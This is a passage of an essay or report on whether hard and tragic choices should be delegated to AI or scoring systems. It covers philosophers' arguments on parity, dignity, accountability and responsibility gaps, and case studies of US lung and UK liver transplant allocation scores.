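The draft describes a framework still at an early stage. The philosopher Kit Fine was supplying mathematics to represent approximate differences in value between options, and engineers were using it to build models. Chang acknowledges many difficulties, including Wang's Identification Problem, which applies here because a system can hand over only the hard choices it recognises.

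### Goodman's hard limits

Goodman accepts Chang's account of parity but goes further. He concludes that AI cannot resolve a hard choice, however intelligent it becomes, because a single score cannot represent parity. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, once described its goal as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Goodman thinks hard choices make the second part impossible. A machine also cannot always learn a person's objective by watching her, because she may have no settled preference until she chooses.

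Goodman tests this on fairness in hiring, where one survey lists more than twenty definitions, some of which conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are suitable. Software that picks exactly the suitable applicants satisfies equal opportunity, which requires it to accept the same share of suitable men as of suitable women. But it violates demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates for men and women, because it accepts 60% of the men and 40% of the women. To accept 50 from each group, it would have to reject ten suitable men and accept ten unsuitable women. Goodman holds that some conceptions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

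A conflict between definitions of fairness does not prove that they are on a par. One could be better for hiring and another for bail, and some of the people who disagree could be mistaken. Goodman says that once people have committed to a conception of fairness, an AI system can put it into effect. That supports leaving the definition to people, but it doesn't show that a person must decide every application. Later cases still call for caution because, as he points out, there is no obvious way to tell in advance when a hard choice will arise.

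Goodman is harsher than Chang about drifting when the ethical stakes are high. He cites Hannah Arendt's remarks on people who went along with the Nazis without conviction, and calls it unconscionable to delegate choices that commit people to an understanding of what matters to them. This goes well beyond what parity can justify. Arendt's example is disturbing because of what those people helped to do, whereas in a hard choice a person can, by definition, rationally choose any of the options.

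### Grounds that do not depend on parity

Scott Robbins, another philosopher, argues against delegating evaluative judgements to machines. These are judgements that something is good, fair or suitable, rather than predictions of events, so his restriction covers easy choices as well as hard ones. One argument for it is that evaluative outputs are difficult to check. If software predicts that the father will fall within a year, people can wait and see whether he does, but no later event settles whether the software was right to rate care home B as best for him.

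Chang's draft gives two examples of what can go wrong. Amazon wanted software to find the best job applicants, but trained it to find people who resembled past hires. Most of those hires were men, and the software marked down CVs that mentioned things like captaining a women's chess club. Another American system was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted their costs instead. Black patients tended to receive less care unless they were much sicker, so the system missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified. In both cases the developers replaced an evaluative question with a measurable one.

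These failures justify close scrutiny of what a system measures, but not a complete ban. People's evaluative judgements are hard to check too, and some evaluative choices are easy. If care home B beats C on everything the family values, software can rank B above C without replacing anyone's judgement. Chang herself proposes that machines work with information about values, drawn from people's considered judgements, and she expects them to rank options in easy cases.

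In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) makes an argument from dignity that would apply even if the machine were always right. She considers decisions in which someone already has a duty to the person affected, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor treating a patient. She draws on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents. In her view, a defendant facing a life sentence deserves to have someone understand what the sentence will mean for his particular life, endorse the judgment and deliver it to him. A judge who only reports a machine's conclusion has not done this, even if she would have reached the same conclusion herself.

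Susienka disputes the reply that a machine would respect people equally by treating them all alike, arguing that equal treatment is not the same as having another person recognise you as a moral equal. She also thinks delegation harms the people who delegate, because they lose practice in taking responsibility for one another and for their society's rules. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

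This argument explains why a criminal sentence may be an easy choice in Chang's sense and still call for a judge who takes responsibility for it, which parity cannot explain. The argument is weaker when applied to real institutions. An official who spends three minutes on a file may fail to recognise the person concerned, and a patient may prefer a more accurate diagnosis to a wrong one made with more attention. Susienka could reply that institutions should give officials more time, but that costs money which might have paid for treatment. Her argument is strongest where a person can use the machine's calculation and still examine the case, accept or reject the result, and explain it. She doubts that the power to override a machine achieves this, because reviewers face pressure to conform. A later section examines the evidence on reviewers.

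Zeynep Engin and David Hand base a third argument on accountability. In 2025 they proposed a Non-Delegable Core, a class of government decisions that no algorithm may legitimately make, however capable it is. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, restate the idea. The class contains decisions that involve at least one of the following:

- fundamental rights
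- coercive power
- irreversible consequences
- moral judgement about a particular context that nobody can fully specify in advance

On this view, a person must take part in making these decisions, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough. An algorithm cannot bear responsibility, however good its output, whereas the public can sanction, remove or overrule a human official. Engin and colleagues add that better systems make the problem worse, because people become less able to second-guess them and more inclined to defer.

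Engin and colleagues argue that the Core consists of decisions for which rules written beforehand are inadequate. This is their reply to the objection that the decisions already belong to people because people wrote the rules. When an algorithm applies a principle to circumstances those people did not foresee, having written the rules does not make the decision theirs. The EDPS's example of a claimant whose hardship does not appear in any document fits this reply well.

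But the reply doesn't fit everything on the list. Voting is a fundamental right, yet software can apply a minimum voting age of 18 without overlooking anything. An automatic fine for filing a tax return late is an exercise of coercive power, yet few people would demand that an official decide each case. Either the Core includes many routine decisions, or only decisions that need judgement belong in it. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to further work.

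Accountability also depends less on a person being present at the decision than Engin and colleagues suggest. They describe a minister in the traditional system as personally responsible for every decision made under their authority, though the minister is absent from nearly all of them. Parliament could hold a minister responsible for an algorithm's decisions in the same way. Engin and colleagues could answer that an official used to handle each case and could notice when a rule didn't fit. That answer is good for a child-protection case but less convincing for the late tax return.

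They concede that well-designed algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. They also extend the Core to patterns across many small decisions, such as the effect of millions of content-moderation decisions on public debate. They require continuous monitoring of these patterns and the power to correct them, since no official could be present for each decision. Even under the strictest of these three arguments, machines may handle some cases while people watch the results.

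### Objections to handing hard choices back

Schulz argues in *Parity versus Ignorance* (2023) that hard choices reflect only ignorance. If so, Chang's argument fails at its first step. Commitment doesn't create the answer, and a sufficiently well-informed machine might find it. As Kozlovski says, it would be absurd to ignore a correct answer about your ideal job merely because the decision is personal.

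Chang replies with cases in which the chooser is the authority. Someone might have to choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, based only on which she thinks would hurt more. She could judge that neither is worse, and that slightly reducing one would still not make the other worse. Where the chooser lacks this authority, Chang argues that practical certainty is enough. You can be certain enough that you turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check, and similarly certain that neither of two careers is better.

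The pain example is persuasive, though people can be unsure about their own experiences, especially about a year of headaches they have not yet had. Extending the argument to the father's welfare is a further step, since neither he nor his daughter has perfect authority about it. Even if Schulz were right, the person who must live with the result would still have a strong claim to decide under uncertainty, as long as no machine actually has the missing knowledge. Chang adds that a system able to report hard choices could be useful even if her explanation of them is wrong.

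A more practical objection is that people often settle hard choices carelessly. Chang herself remarks that law schools are full of drifters. If the daughter would have picked whichever home had a vacancy, giving the choice back to her seems to achieve little. One answer is that a chance to commit, like the right to vote, has value even for people who do not use it. That answer works when the careless person bears the consequences, but it does not excuse a careless official. An official's choices affect someone else and carry a duty to think them through, which a person choosing her own career does not have.

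Wang's main example against making the hand-back compulsory is the self-driving car, which cannot keep stopping to consult its driver. Chang anticipates the general problem and replies that a field full of hard choices may be less suitable for AI, in which case the inefficiency is a useful warning. That conclusion is hard to accept for cars, and it doesn't follow from her premises. A human driver with half a second to react does not commit to anything either, so the machine deprives nobody of a commitment. Chang also allows an arbitrary choice when there is an extrinsic reason for it, and haste is that kind of reason. People can still decide in advance how cautious the car should be, and review that decision when they have time. Susienka avoids the objection by limiting her argument to decisions that are not urgent in this way.

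Wang's other objection is that nobody held older software to this standard. This is partly because much of it gave information to a person who then decided, as Chang says of a calculator that works out a tip. The mortgage algorithms, however, had authority over applicants. Long acceptance is weak evidence that this was legitimate, because a rejected applicant had little say in how the bank decided. Still, Wang's comparison shows that the demand for a human decision cannot depend on whether software is called "AI". The demand applies equally to a points table and a language model that settle the same serious choice without consulting anyone, and it has little force against either when they are picking a route to the shops.

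### Trivial and grave hard choices

Chang's definition covers small choices as well as those about careers and care homes. Choosing a toaster or a hairstyle can be hard, because hardness depends on how the options relate, not on how much they matter. Choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona may be hard in the same sense as the choice Sartre's student faced, although the student has far more to lose from an arbitrary pick.

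The view implies very little in practice for choosing a toaster or a holiday. Someone may want to commit to Lisbon because of what the choice shows about her, and a good system would let her. If she would rather not spend an evening deciding, she has an extrinsic reason to accept whatever the software suggests, and by Chang's account she can drift without being irrational. The software should not claim that Lisbon is better when it isn't, but it need not interrupt to ask her to deliberate.

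Kozlovski rejects the idea that the stakes determine what people may delegate, since people reasonably let software trade shares and approve loans. He is right that high stakes alone don't require a human decision, but once a choice is hard, the stakes affect whether handing it back to a person is worth the trouble. The father's choice will shape the rest of his life and can probably wait a few days. A system that followed this view would remove care home C if it were worse in every respect that mattered to the family, set out what he would gain and lose at home and in care home B, and tell him and his daughter that the scores do not settle the matter. If he can decide, he should make the commitment, while she decides how much care she is willing to give.

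## The view that people set the trade-off and machines apply it

The father and his daughter can take a few days to decide, but hospital staff placing a donated pair of lungs have only hours. If a committee deliberated over every pair, some would become unusable before it finished. In transplant systems, people therefore settle the conflict beforehand by deciding how much urgency, expected survival and distance should count. Software then applies their numbers to everyone on the waiting list when a donor's organs become available.

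Defenders of this arrangement say that the people who set the weights remain responsible for the results, provided they choose the weights knowingly and in public, answer to someone for the choice, monitor what happens to patients, and revise the weights when something goes wrong. This view is compatible with much of what Chang says. A committee that considers two weightings to be on a par can still commit to one of them for every patient at once. The view conflicts with hers when the software ranks two patients whom the committee would have found hard to rank.

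### Control without deciding each case

Scholars of legislatures have contrasted delegation with abdication. In *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), the American political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins answered the complaint that Congress had given away its power over spending to its own committees and to executive agencies. They argued that a legislature can stay in control while rarely intervening, because an agency that expects punishment for straying from the legislature's wishes has a reason to follow them.

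They described four ways a legislature can control an agency. It can write the terms of the agency's task and rewards, screen the people who will do the work, require reports from them, and give another body the power to check or block them. All four have rough counterparts for a scoring system. The formula sets out the task, simulations before launch serve as the screening, published results for each group of patients serve as the reports, and a court or review board can be the check.

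The comparison does not extend to motives, though. An official may correct a mistake for fear of a reprimand, so an oversight committee's silence can mean that officials are behaving well. But a points table keeps producing the same error until a person changes it. Silence from the people who oversee software is therefore poor evidence that they control it, and they need reports on results even more than Congress does.

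American constitutional law has a related test. Congress may let an agency make rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, a phrase from a 1928 Supreme Court case about tariffs. The test is easy to pass. The Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since the 1930s, and it declined to revive the doctrine in 2025, as Caputo (2026) notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. A scoring system's instructions may not be intelligible, even though they are exact to two decimal places and would seem to pass easily. A legislator who reads that distance counts for 15% of a score may have no idea which patients that helps.

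*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies this body of law to the newer question of which AI governance decisions people could hand to AI systems. Caputo compares AI systems to expert agencies, which know more than the legislatures that created them and may drift from their purpose. Lawmakers and courts have long had to balance an agency's capability against its faithfulness to that purpose, because constant intervention would waste its expertise. One lesson he draws is that delegation should serve specific, limited purposes and that some matters might stay off limits altogether, much as in Engin and Hand's Non-Delegable Core. He suggests that people should design the thresholds for critical risks and the rules for autonomous military AI, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI system that does so.

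He also thinks procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge who can't assess the chemistry behind a pollution rule can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than plausible ones it made up afterwards. Public comment helps too, because people who will live under a rule often know things the experts don't. He also insists that relying on someone else's competence is not always a mistake.

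In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system researches and proposes the threshold at which a developer must carry out a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it. This stretches the view considerably, because the machine now proposes the trade-off as well as applying it. The accountable person may understand the proposal no better than a legislator understands the 15%. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often fits AI badly. His requirement that the stated reasons be the true ones is easiest to meet with a points table, because the breakdown of a patient's score is the reason for the patient's rank. A language model, however, can write a convincing justification that had no part in producing its answer. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's workings will eventually give a better guarantee of true reasons than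 people get from human officials.

### Choosing among rules for donor livers

When a donor liver becomes available, the allocation rule determines how far it may travel. Offering it over a wider area gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but the liver spends longer on ice and the journey costs more. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used a simulation model of liver transplantation in the United States, with historical records from the national registry, to test hundreds of versions of the allocation rule across seven distribution schemes.

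One version ranked every candidate for a liver in the country by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Suppose the penalty is p points for every 100 miles, and one patient has an urgency of 30 and is 600 miles away, while another has an urgency of 25 and is 100 miles away. The first scores 30 − 6p and the second 25 − p. They tie when p = 1, and any heavier penalty sends the liver to the nearer, less sick patient. Once someone has fixed p, that choice settles how urgency trades off against distance, and the software only calculates and compares the scores.

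It's hard to choose p sensibly by thinking about two patients, so the researchers recorded what happened to the whole population under each version: total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance, and the spread of transplants across levels of severity. They plotted the Pareto frontier to show which versions anyone could rule out, whatever their priorities, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

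This is close to the best case for the view. Hardly anyone has an opinion about p, but citizens and their representatives can argue about how many deaths they would accept for a more even spread between regions. The policymakers still depend on the modellers to measure the right things. If the modellers had ignored regional differences, a rule that left one region badly off could have looked efficient.

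Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging reduces waste, because an organ with no suitable recipient nearby may have one further away, and in principle every region could gain. But a rule that treats all patients equally wherever they live often takes so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that those regions end up worse off than before. Okada proposes a search procedure that finds near-optimal priorities while leaving each region at least about as well off as it was alone.

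That last requirement is also a value judgement. It gives well-supplied regions a reason to stay in the pool and protects the advantage of patients who happen to live there. An engineer can solve the optimisation with or without it.

### Weights for lung patients

The United States has put something like this view into practice in allocating donor lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. Until 2023, software sorted candidates into categories, partly by distance and blood type, and staff offered lungs to one category after another. A very sick patient just outside a boundary could rank below a healthier one just inside it. On 9 March 2023 the OPTN replaced the categories with continuous distribution, under which every candidate gets a score out of 100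 for each offer and the candidate with the highest score is offered the lungs first. This is a fixed-rule system in the same sense as Auckland's.

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the maximum points for each attribute, before and after a change that took effect in May 2026.

| Attribute | From 2023 | From May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
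| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Under 18 when registered | 20 | 18.89 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies against many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Earlier donation of an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency, which depends on distance | 10 | 15 |

The weights do not tell the whole story, because a formula converts each patient's circumstances into points. If d is the number of days a candidate can expect to live in the coming year without a transplant, the original urgency points were:

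25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

A candidate with a full year of expected survival got no urgency points, and one with none got all 25. A candidate halfway between them got only about 4, because the curve is steep near zero expected survival. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line, so a candidate halfway up that scale got 12.5. The two attributes have equal weights, but candidates in the middle of each scale get very different scores. Whoever chose the steep curve decided to concentrate the urgency points on people close to death, and the weights alone don't show that decision.

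Before the OPTN settled the weights, analysts worked backwards from past allocations to find the weights that best reproduced the old policy's rankings. This method shows what a policy has been doing, including anything unfair, so someone still has to decide where to depart from it. In one such analysis, proximity was the most important attribute, but the OPTN gave distance only 10 points. The OPTN also invited patients and professionals to compare the attributes in pairs, and it put the proposal out for public comment. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's training slides, *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021), already listed 25 points for each kind of survival and 15 for biology about eighteen months before launch.

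### What happened to blood type O

The new score soon put patients with blood type O at a disadvantage. They can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs suit patients of any blood type. The old categories had put candidates with exactly the donor's blood type ahead of those who were merely compatible, which kept many type O lungs for type O patients. Continuous distribution replaced that protection with a few points, so candidates with other blood types could more easily outrank type O patients.

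According to HRSA, the OPTN changed how the score accounts for blood type on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after launch. Type O candidates then got the full 5 points, compared with 2.24 for type B, 0.30 for type A and none for type AB. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (2025) estimated that the new points would have given type O candidates about 58 more transplants (95% confidence interval 35 to 81) and about five fewer deaths. Because the points do not increase the supply of lungs, the revision shifted transplants from some patients to others, and an identifiable person or body should be responsible for that kind of decision.

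The correction was incomplete. In October 2025 the OPTN's lung committee was still looking for ways to raise transplant rates for type O candidates (OPTN, 2025). *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under continuous distribution. Short candidates, women and some highly sensitised patients (those with many antibodies) seemed to have better access. But type O patients, the most highly sensitised patients and those at hospitals that turn down many organs remained at a disadvantage.

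This episode mostly supports the view. The people in charge could see which group was losing out, find the number that caused this and change it for the whole country on one day. A similar bias in the private judgement of hundreds of surgeons would be much harder to correct. But years of expert work and public consultation had not prevented the problem, so "choosing the weights knowingly" has to mean something weaker than foreseeing all their effects, such as testing the likely ones and expecting some surprises.

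### An emergency change to the score

The next revision was much more contentious. In October 2025 HRSA reported a rise in lungs allocated out of sequence, meaning that staff offered them to someone other than the next patient on the list. The rise had coincided with the 2023 policy. The lung committee had proposed more help for type O candidates, but the OPTN Board told it to first make lungs easier to place, reasoning that out-of-sequence offers could undermine any new points.

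The committee had only a few weeks, which constrained the modelling, according to the summary of the Board's 20 November meeting (OPTN, 2025). In the simulations, deaths on the waiting list rose once placement efficiency counted for more than 15% of the score. With a weight of 15% and a new curve for distance, lungs travelled less far and fewer hospitals appeared near the top of each list. That combination avoided most of the harm to type O patients and children, though short patients remained vulnerable.

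The committee's members all said they were uncomfortable changing the score, partly because out-of-sequence offers were already falling. Nine of them backed the 15% option as the most responsible one if the Board decided it had to act immediately, and three abstained. The Board adopted it as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 and left public comment until later.

An increase from 10% to 15% sounds modest. The published formulas make it possible to work out what it means for patients at different distances:

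| Nautical miles from the donor | Old points (out of 10) | New points (out of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.75 |

A candidate 400 nautical miles from the donor used to have an advantage of about 1.3 points over one 1,000 miles away. Raising the weight alone would have increased the advantage to 1.9 points, but the higher weight and the new curve together increase it to 9, nearly twice the maximum for blood type. Suppose two candidates differ only in distance and expected survival without a transplant, and the nearer one can expect to live through the whole year. The farther candidate used to come first if she could expect to live less than about 275 days, but that threshold is now about 102 days.

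So the curve matters much more than the headline percentage, at least for these two patients. The Board had heard the committee's findings about the curve, but its resolution gives only the percentage. Anyone who judged the change by the resolution alone would have badly underestimated it.

The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (2026) strongly opposed the change. It argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had already returned to its earlier level by the time of the vote. It also doubted that the score had caused the rise, because similar rises had followed wider sharing of livers in 2020 and kidneys in 2021. The committee had asked for further modelling, but nobody completed it before the change took effect. The society feared that type O patients and others who are hard to match would suffer, and it pointed out that federal rules require a patient's place of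 residence to matter as little as possible.

The Association of Organ Procurement Organizations, whose members recover and place donated organs, agreed that staff should generally follow the list. But in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, it asked the OPTN to send the change back for full modelling. It said many out-of-sequence offers happen because hospitals decline organs late in the process, a problem that a new weight for distance would not fix. It also said such offers can keep organs from going to waste, and noted that 11,345 organs recovered in 2025 never reached a patient.

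The new scores took effect on 7 May 2026, and the public could comment until 3 July. Shortly before the deadline, the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, said that nearly 350 people had used its website to comment. The emergency amendment expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it following the comments. In June, staff were still developing reports that would show out-of-sequence allocation separately for each organ, which a Board member wanted in order to judge the change (OPTN, 2026). The Board's agenda for 20 August listed no vote on lungs (OPTN, 2026).

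People changed the weights and can change them back, and the amendment will lapse if they do nothing, so this wasn't abdication to a machine. But the process falls short of what the view requires, because the public had no say beforehand and the experts hadn't finished checking the effects. It's also hard to say who was responsible. The committee advised against acting, the Board acted, and OPTN (2026), in a later summary, describes the change as a response to a directive from HRSA. A patient who loses a place on the list could reasonably complain to any of the three and be told that someone else made the decision.

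Caputo's 2026 article suggests that agencies should have to recognise when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies, and then follow the process for amending a rule. The new distance curve would surely count as an amendment. But Caputo also warns that this process can be slow. A recent revision of one American air-quality standard took three years to change a single number and drew 700,000 comments. If the OPTN had needed that long to help type O patients in 2023, more of them would probably have died waiting. Emergency powers with an expiry date are a reasonable compromise when there is a real emergency.

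### A liver score with a five-year horizon

The United Kingdom allocates livers differently. Since 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, has offered many livers to adults according to a Transplant Benefit Score. Statistical models predict how long each patient would survive over the next five years with the offered liver, and how long without a transplant. The score is the difference between the two predictions. Among patients outside the most urgent category, the service generally offers the liver first to the one with the highest score. The scheme in effect maximises the years of life gained within five years of each offer.

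The score counts only one thing, so it has no list of weights to argue about. The value judgement lies mainly in the five-year limit. Suppose a woman of 30 would live for 45 years with a new liver and four without it, while a man of 62 would live for 15 years with it and two without. She would gain 41 years and he would gain 13. Within the five-year limit, though, her gain is one year and his is three, so he comes first.

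In 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that some patients and doctors believed the scheme was unfair to younger people for reasons like this. That year, Attia and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that the models gave implausible results for some patients with liver cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant has replied that fewer people die on the waiting list than before the scheme, and that its advisory group monitors the results and can change the score.

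Fewer deaths count strongly in the scheme's favour, but the complaint about age remains, because a rule can save more lives in total and still shift risk towards one group. The American lung score explicitly favours the young by giving nearly 19 points to anyone who registered before turning 18, and people who think that is too many can say so. In the British scheme, an effect on age came from the length of a prediction window, where few people outside the field would have thought to look.

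### Political choices that look technical

Some critics call this values laundering, or presenting a political choice as a technical one. It need not be deliberate. A statistician may choose five years because reliable data run out after that, but she has also decided how much a young person's later life counts. If ministers then describe the ranking as what the evidence supports, nobody seems to have made that decision, and there is nobody to hold responsible for it.

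A judgement can even enter through the measurements. American laboratories used to estimate kidney function with an equation that treated Black patients differently and made their kidneys appear healthier. As a result, many of them began to accumulate transplant waiting time later than they should have. In 2023 the OPTN required hospitals to restore the lost time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes a study of 181,314 candidates, of whom 21,119 received such a correction, typically of 1.7 years. Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with an initial rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, which gradually shrank. Other candidates saw no significant change. A public debate about how much waiting time should count would not have uncovered the problem, because the fault was in how hospitals measured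 it.

The OPTN's correction shows that a public body can find a hidden judgement and compensate people for it, though it came too late for anyone who had already died. It also suggests that, when the authority consults the public, it should publish the curves, time limits and measurements as well as the weights, along with realistic examples of patients who would move up or down the list. Few members of the public will work through a formula for distance, but most could understand that the patient who is further away now has to be within about 102 days of death, on average, to come first.

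Defenders of the view can add that leaving the choice to professionals hides value judgements at least as well as a formula does. A surgeon who thinks a patient is too old for a transplant may record the reason as clinical, and no outsider can recalculate her decision. By contrast, the calculation about distance needed only the formulas the OPTN had published. This reply is persuasive for simple points tables, but weaker for the survival predictions that feed into them, which combine many medical measurements, and weaker still for a language model with no written formula.

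A committee also cannot commit to a balance for circumstances it never imagined. American lung programmes can ask a review board for an exception when a patient's score seems wrong. The board can help with an unusual illness, but it could hardly have discovered what was happening to type O patients, because each offer followed the rules and the pattern appeared only in the totals. Partly for this reason, the policy scholar Ben Green prefers institutional oversight of a whole system to a human check on each decision. Out-of-sequence offers are a less formal kind of exception. They may get a lung used after several hospitals have refused it, or they may just save staff some trouble. If nobody can tell which, the published weights lose much of their meaning.

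### Good results and the right to decide

The philosopher John Danaher raised a more fundamental objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. He argues that good results are not enough to make such decisions legitimate, and that the people who have to live with them should also be able to take part in the procedure and understand it.

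Danaher's argument builds on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund argued that even if political questions have better and worse answers, and a small group is more likely to find the better ones, it doesn't follow that the group should rule. Knowing more does not by itself give someone authority over others, who may have reasonable grounds for rejecting that authority. Danaher thinks the same applies to an algorithm that outperforms people in ways they can't follow. One response he considers is to keep such systems out of public decisions, which would mean giving up their benefits. Another is to make them easier to understand or pair them more closely with people. He doubts that either will fully work.

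The objection counts against NHS Blood and Transplant's reply about deaths if that reply is meant to settle the matter. A 30-year-old patient can accept that the scheme saves lives and still ask who decided that her life after 35 should not count. To answer her, someone has to give reasons for the five-year limit, and she needs a way to challenge them.

Danaher's objection is less damaging to the view as a whole. He worries mainly about decisions that nobody affected can understand or influence, whereas the view requires people to choose the trade-off in public. Few citizens understand how their tax is calculated, but they can vote for someone who promises to change it, and nobody thinks the tax is illegitimate because software works it out. Patients may even have more influence over a published score than they had over the judgement of individual surgeons. Results also matter to legitimacy,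 since a transparent procedure that let many more patients die would be hard to defend to their families.

Still, the reply works only if participation can affect the decision. The people who wrote to the OPTN in 2026 understood the change well enough to object that it moved five points from medical need and biology to efficiency, but the rule was already in force when they commented. They had a share in the decision only if the Board is still willing to change the rule.

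## The view that delegation relieves people of a burden

Each time the OPTN revised its lung score, it moved some patients down the list so that others could move up, and the people who voted for the change had to live with that. A surgeon who can treat only one of two patients is in a similar position, and so is the daughter if she moves her father out of his house. Any of them might feel guilty even after choosing as well as anyone could have. Danaher (2022), who had also worried about algocracy, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* only that it is sometimes right to leave such a choice to a machine and accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome.

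### Choices that leave a remainder

Danaher calls a choice tragic when obligations or values conflict and no decision can reconcile them. In his example, a physician can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other aged 50. Whichever she saves, she fails someone she had a duty to help, and she may still feel that duty afterwards. Philosophers call this lingering duty a moral remainder.

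The idea comes from Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman. Williams thought moral conflicts behaved more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If a man believes that he married on a Friday and on 18 November 2017, then learns that the date was a Saturday, nothing remains of his mistaken belief. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and at a university in New York, choosing Aruba does not get rid of his wish to be in New York.

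Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist. One argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the physician never had a duty to save both patients. Another is that she should compare how many years of healthy life each patient would gain, and that her duty to one then outweighs her duty to the other. Danaher replies that neither argument removes the conflict for the person who has to choose. He adds that her feeling of conflict should be taken seriously because there may be no single scale for measuring every value, and because each person is unique, so saving one doesn't make up for losing another. Even if readers reject both reasons, he thinks it may be enough that the conflict seems real to her.

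That last step makes the argument easier to accept but weaker. If the problem is only that the physician feels bad, talking to a colleague might help as much as a machine would. And the claim that nobody could fairly blame her requires that there actually is no right answer, not just that there seems to be none.

Some choices are both tragic and hard, but a choice can be one without the other. Choosing between pie and sorbet can be hard and leaves no remainder, while the physician might be sure she saved the right patient and still grieve for the other. Sartre's student probably faced a choice that was both, and Danaher and Chang draw nearly opposite lessons from such cases. Chang thinks the lack of a best option gives the student a chance to decide what he stands for, while Danaher thinks it can be a reason to spare someone the choice. Chang is more persuasive about the student, who is deciding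 how to live his own life, and Danaher is more persuasive about the physician, since her patients gain nothing obvious from her committing herself to one of them. The father's case has both elements, because the decision concerns his life and part of the guilt is hers.

### Ways of coping

Danaher says people cope with tragic choices in three ways. Some persuade themselves that they lost nothing of value, which he calls illusionism. The daughter might tell herself that her father never really liked the house. This would spare her some guilt, but the illusion could collapse the first time he asks to go home. Others face the conflict, choose, and accept responsibility for the result. Danaher agrees that this builds character, but he thinks it also encourages harsh blame for choices that had no good option. The third way is to delegate the choice, for example to a doctor, a lawyer or a coin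 toss.

Delegation can also settle disputes between people. Danaher illustrates this with Joseph Raz's account of authority. Two farmers claim a common field. They agree that they should divide it fairly but disagree about what is fair, so they go to an arbitrator. She does the moral reasoning for them, and they follow her ruling instead of their own opinions. If she only told them to divide the field fairly, she would leave their dispute unresolved. Raz thought legal authorities exist to provide this kind of service.

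By that standard, a chatbot would fail as an authority if it told the daughter "it depends how much his independence matters to you both", although that might still be good advice. The farmers already know what they disagree about, but the daughter may not.

But Raz's example gives only limited support to Danaher's conclusion. Both farmers accepted the arbitrator, whereas the father has no say if his daughter consults a chatbot alone. The arbitrator also takes on the responsibility that the farmers give up. She can explain her ruling, and they can complain if she took a bribe. So the example supports letting someone else decide, but it doesn't show that having nobody responsible is acceptable. In later work, Raz limited legitimate authority to matters in which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. Dividing a field probably meets that condition, but choosing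 where to spend one's last years may not.

People easily overlook that someone they delegate to may suffer in their place. Danaher's example is content moderation. Facebook employs thousands of people to look at posts that users have reported or that might break its rules. Some of what these moderators see is traumatic, and they spare everyone else from seeing it. As far as anyone can tell, present machines can do such work without distress, so delegating to them relieves people without burdening anyone else. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought that similar arguments could apply to drone operators and to people who review footage from police body cameras. She expected to keep arguing for closing gaps in accountability, though with more nuance.

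The example supports automation better than it supports giving up responsibility. Moderators suffer largely because of what they have to watch, and software can reduce how much they watch even if the company remains fully responsible for its rules. The harder part of the job is resolving conflicts of value, such as when a violent video is also important evidence of a crime. Facebook's managers can settle these conflicts in a policy without watching thousands of videos.

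Danaher's proposal applies only when the choice is really tragic, the system is reliable, and the system deals with the moral trade-offs instead of ignoring them. He also worries that people who always delegate may lose the ability to work out what is right, and might then delegate everything. He replies that people should delegate some choices and keep plenty of others, with the right balance depending on the person and the society. This is sensible but not very specific, and people who are losing the skill may find it hard to notice. A later section covers the evidence on whether skills decline.

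### How societies avoid choosing

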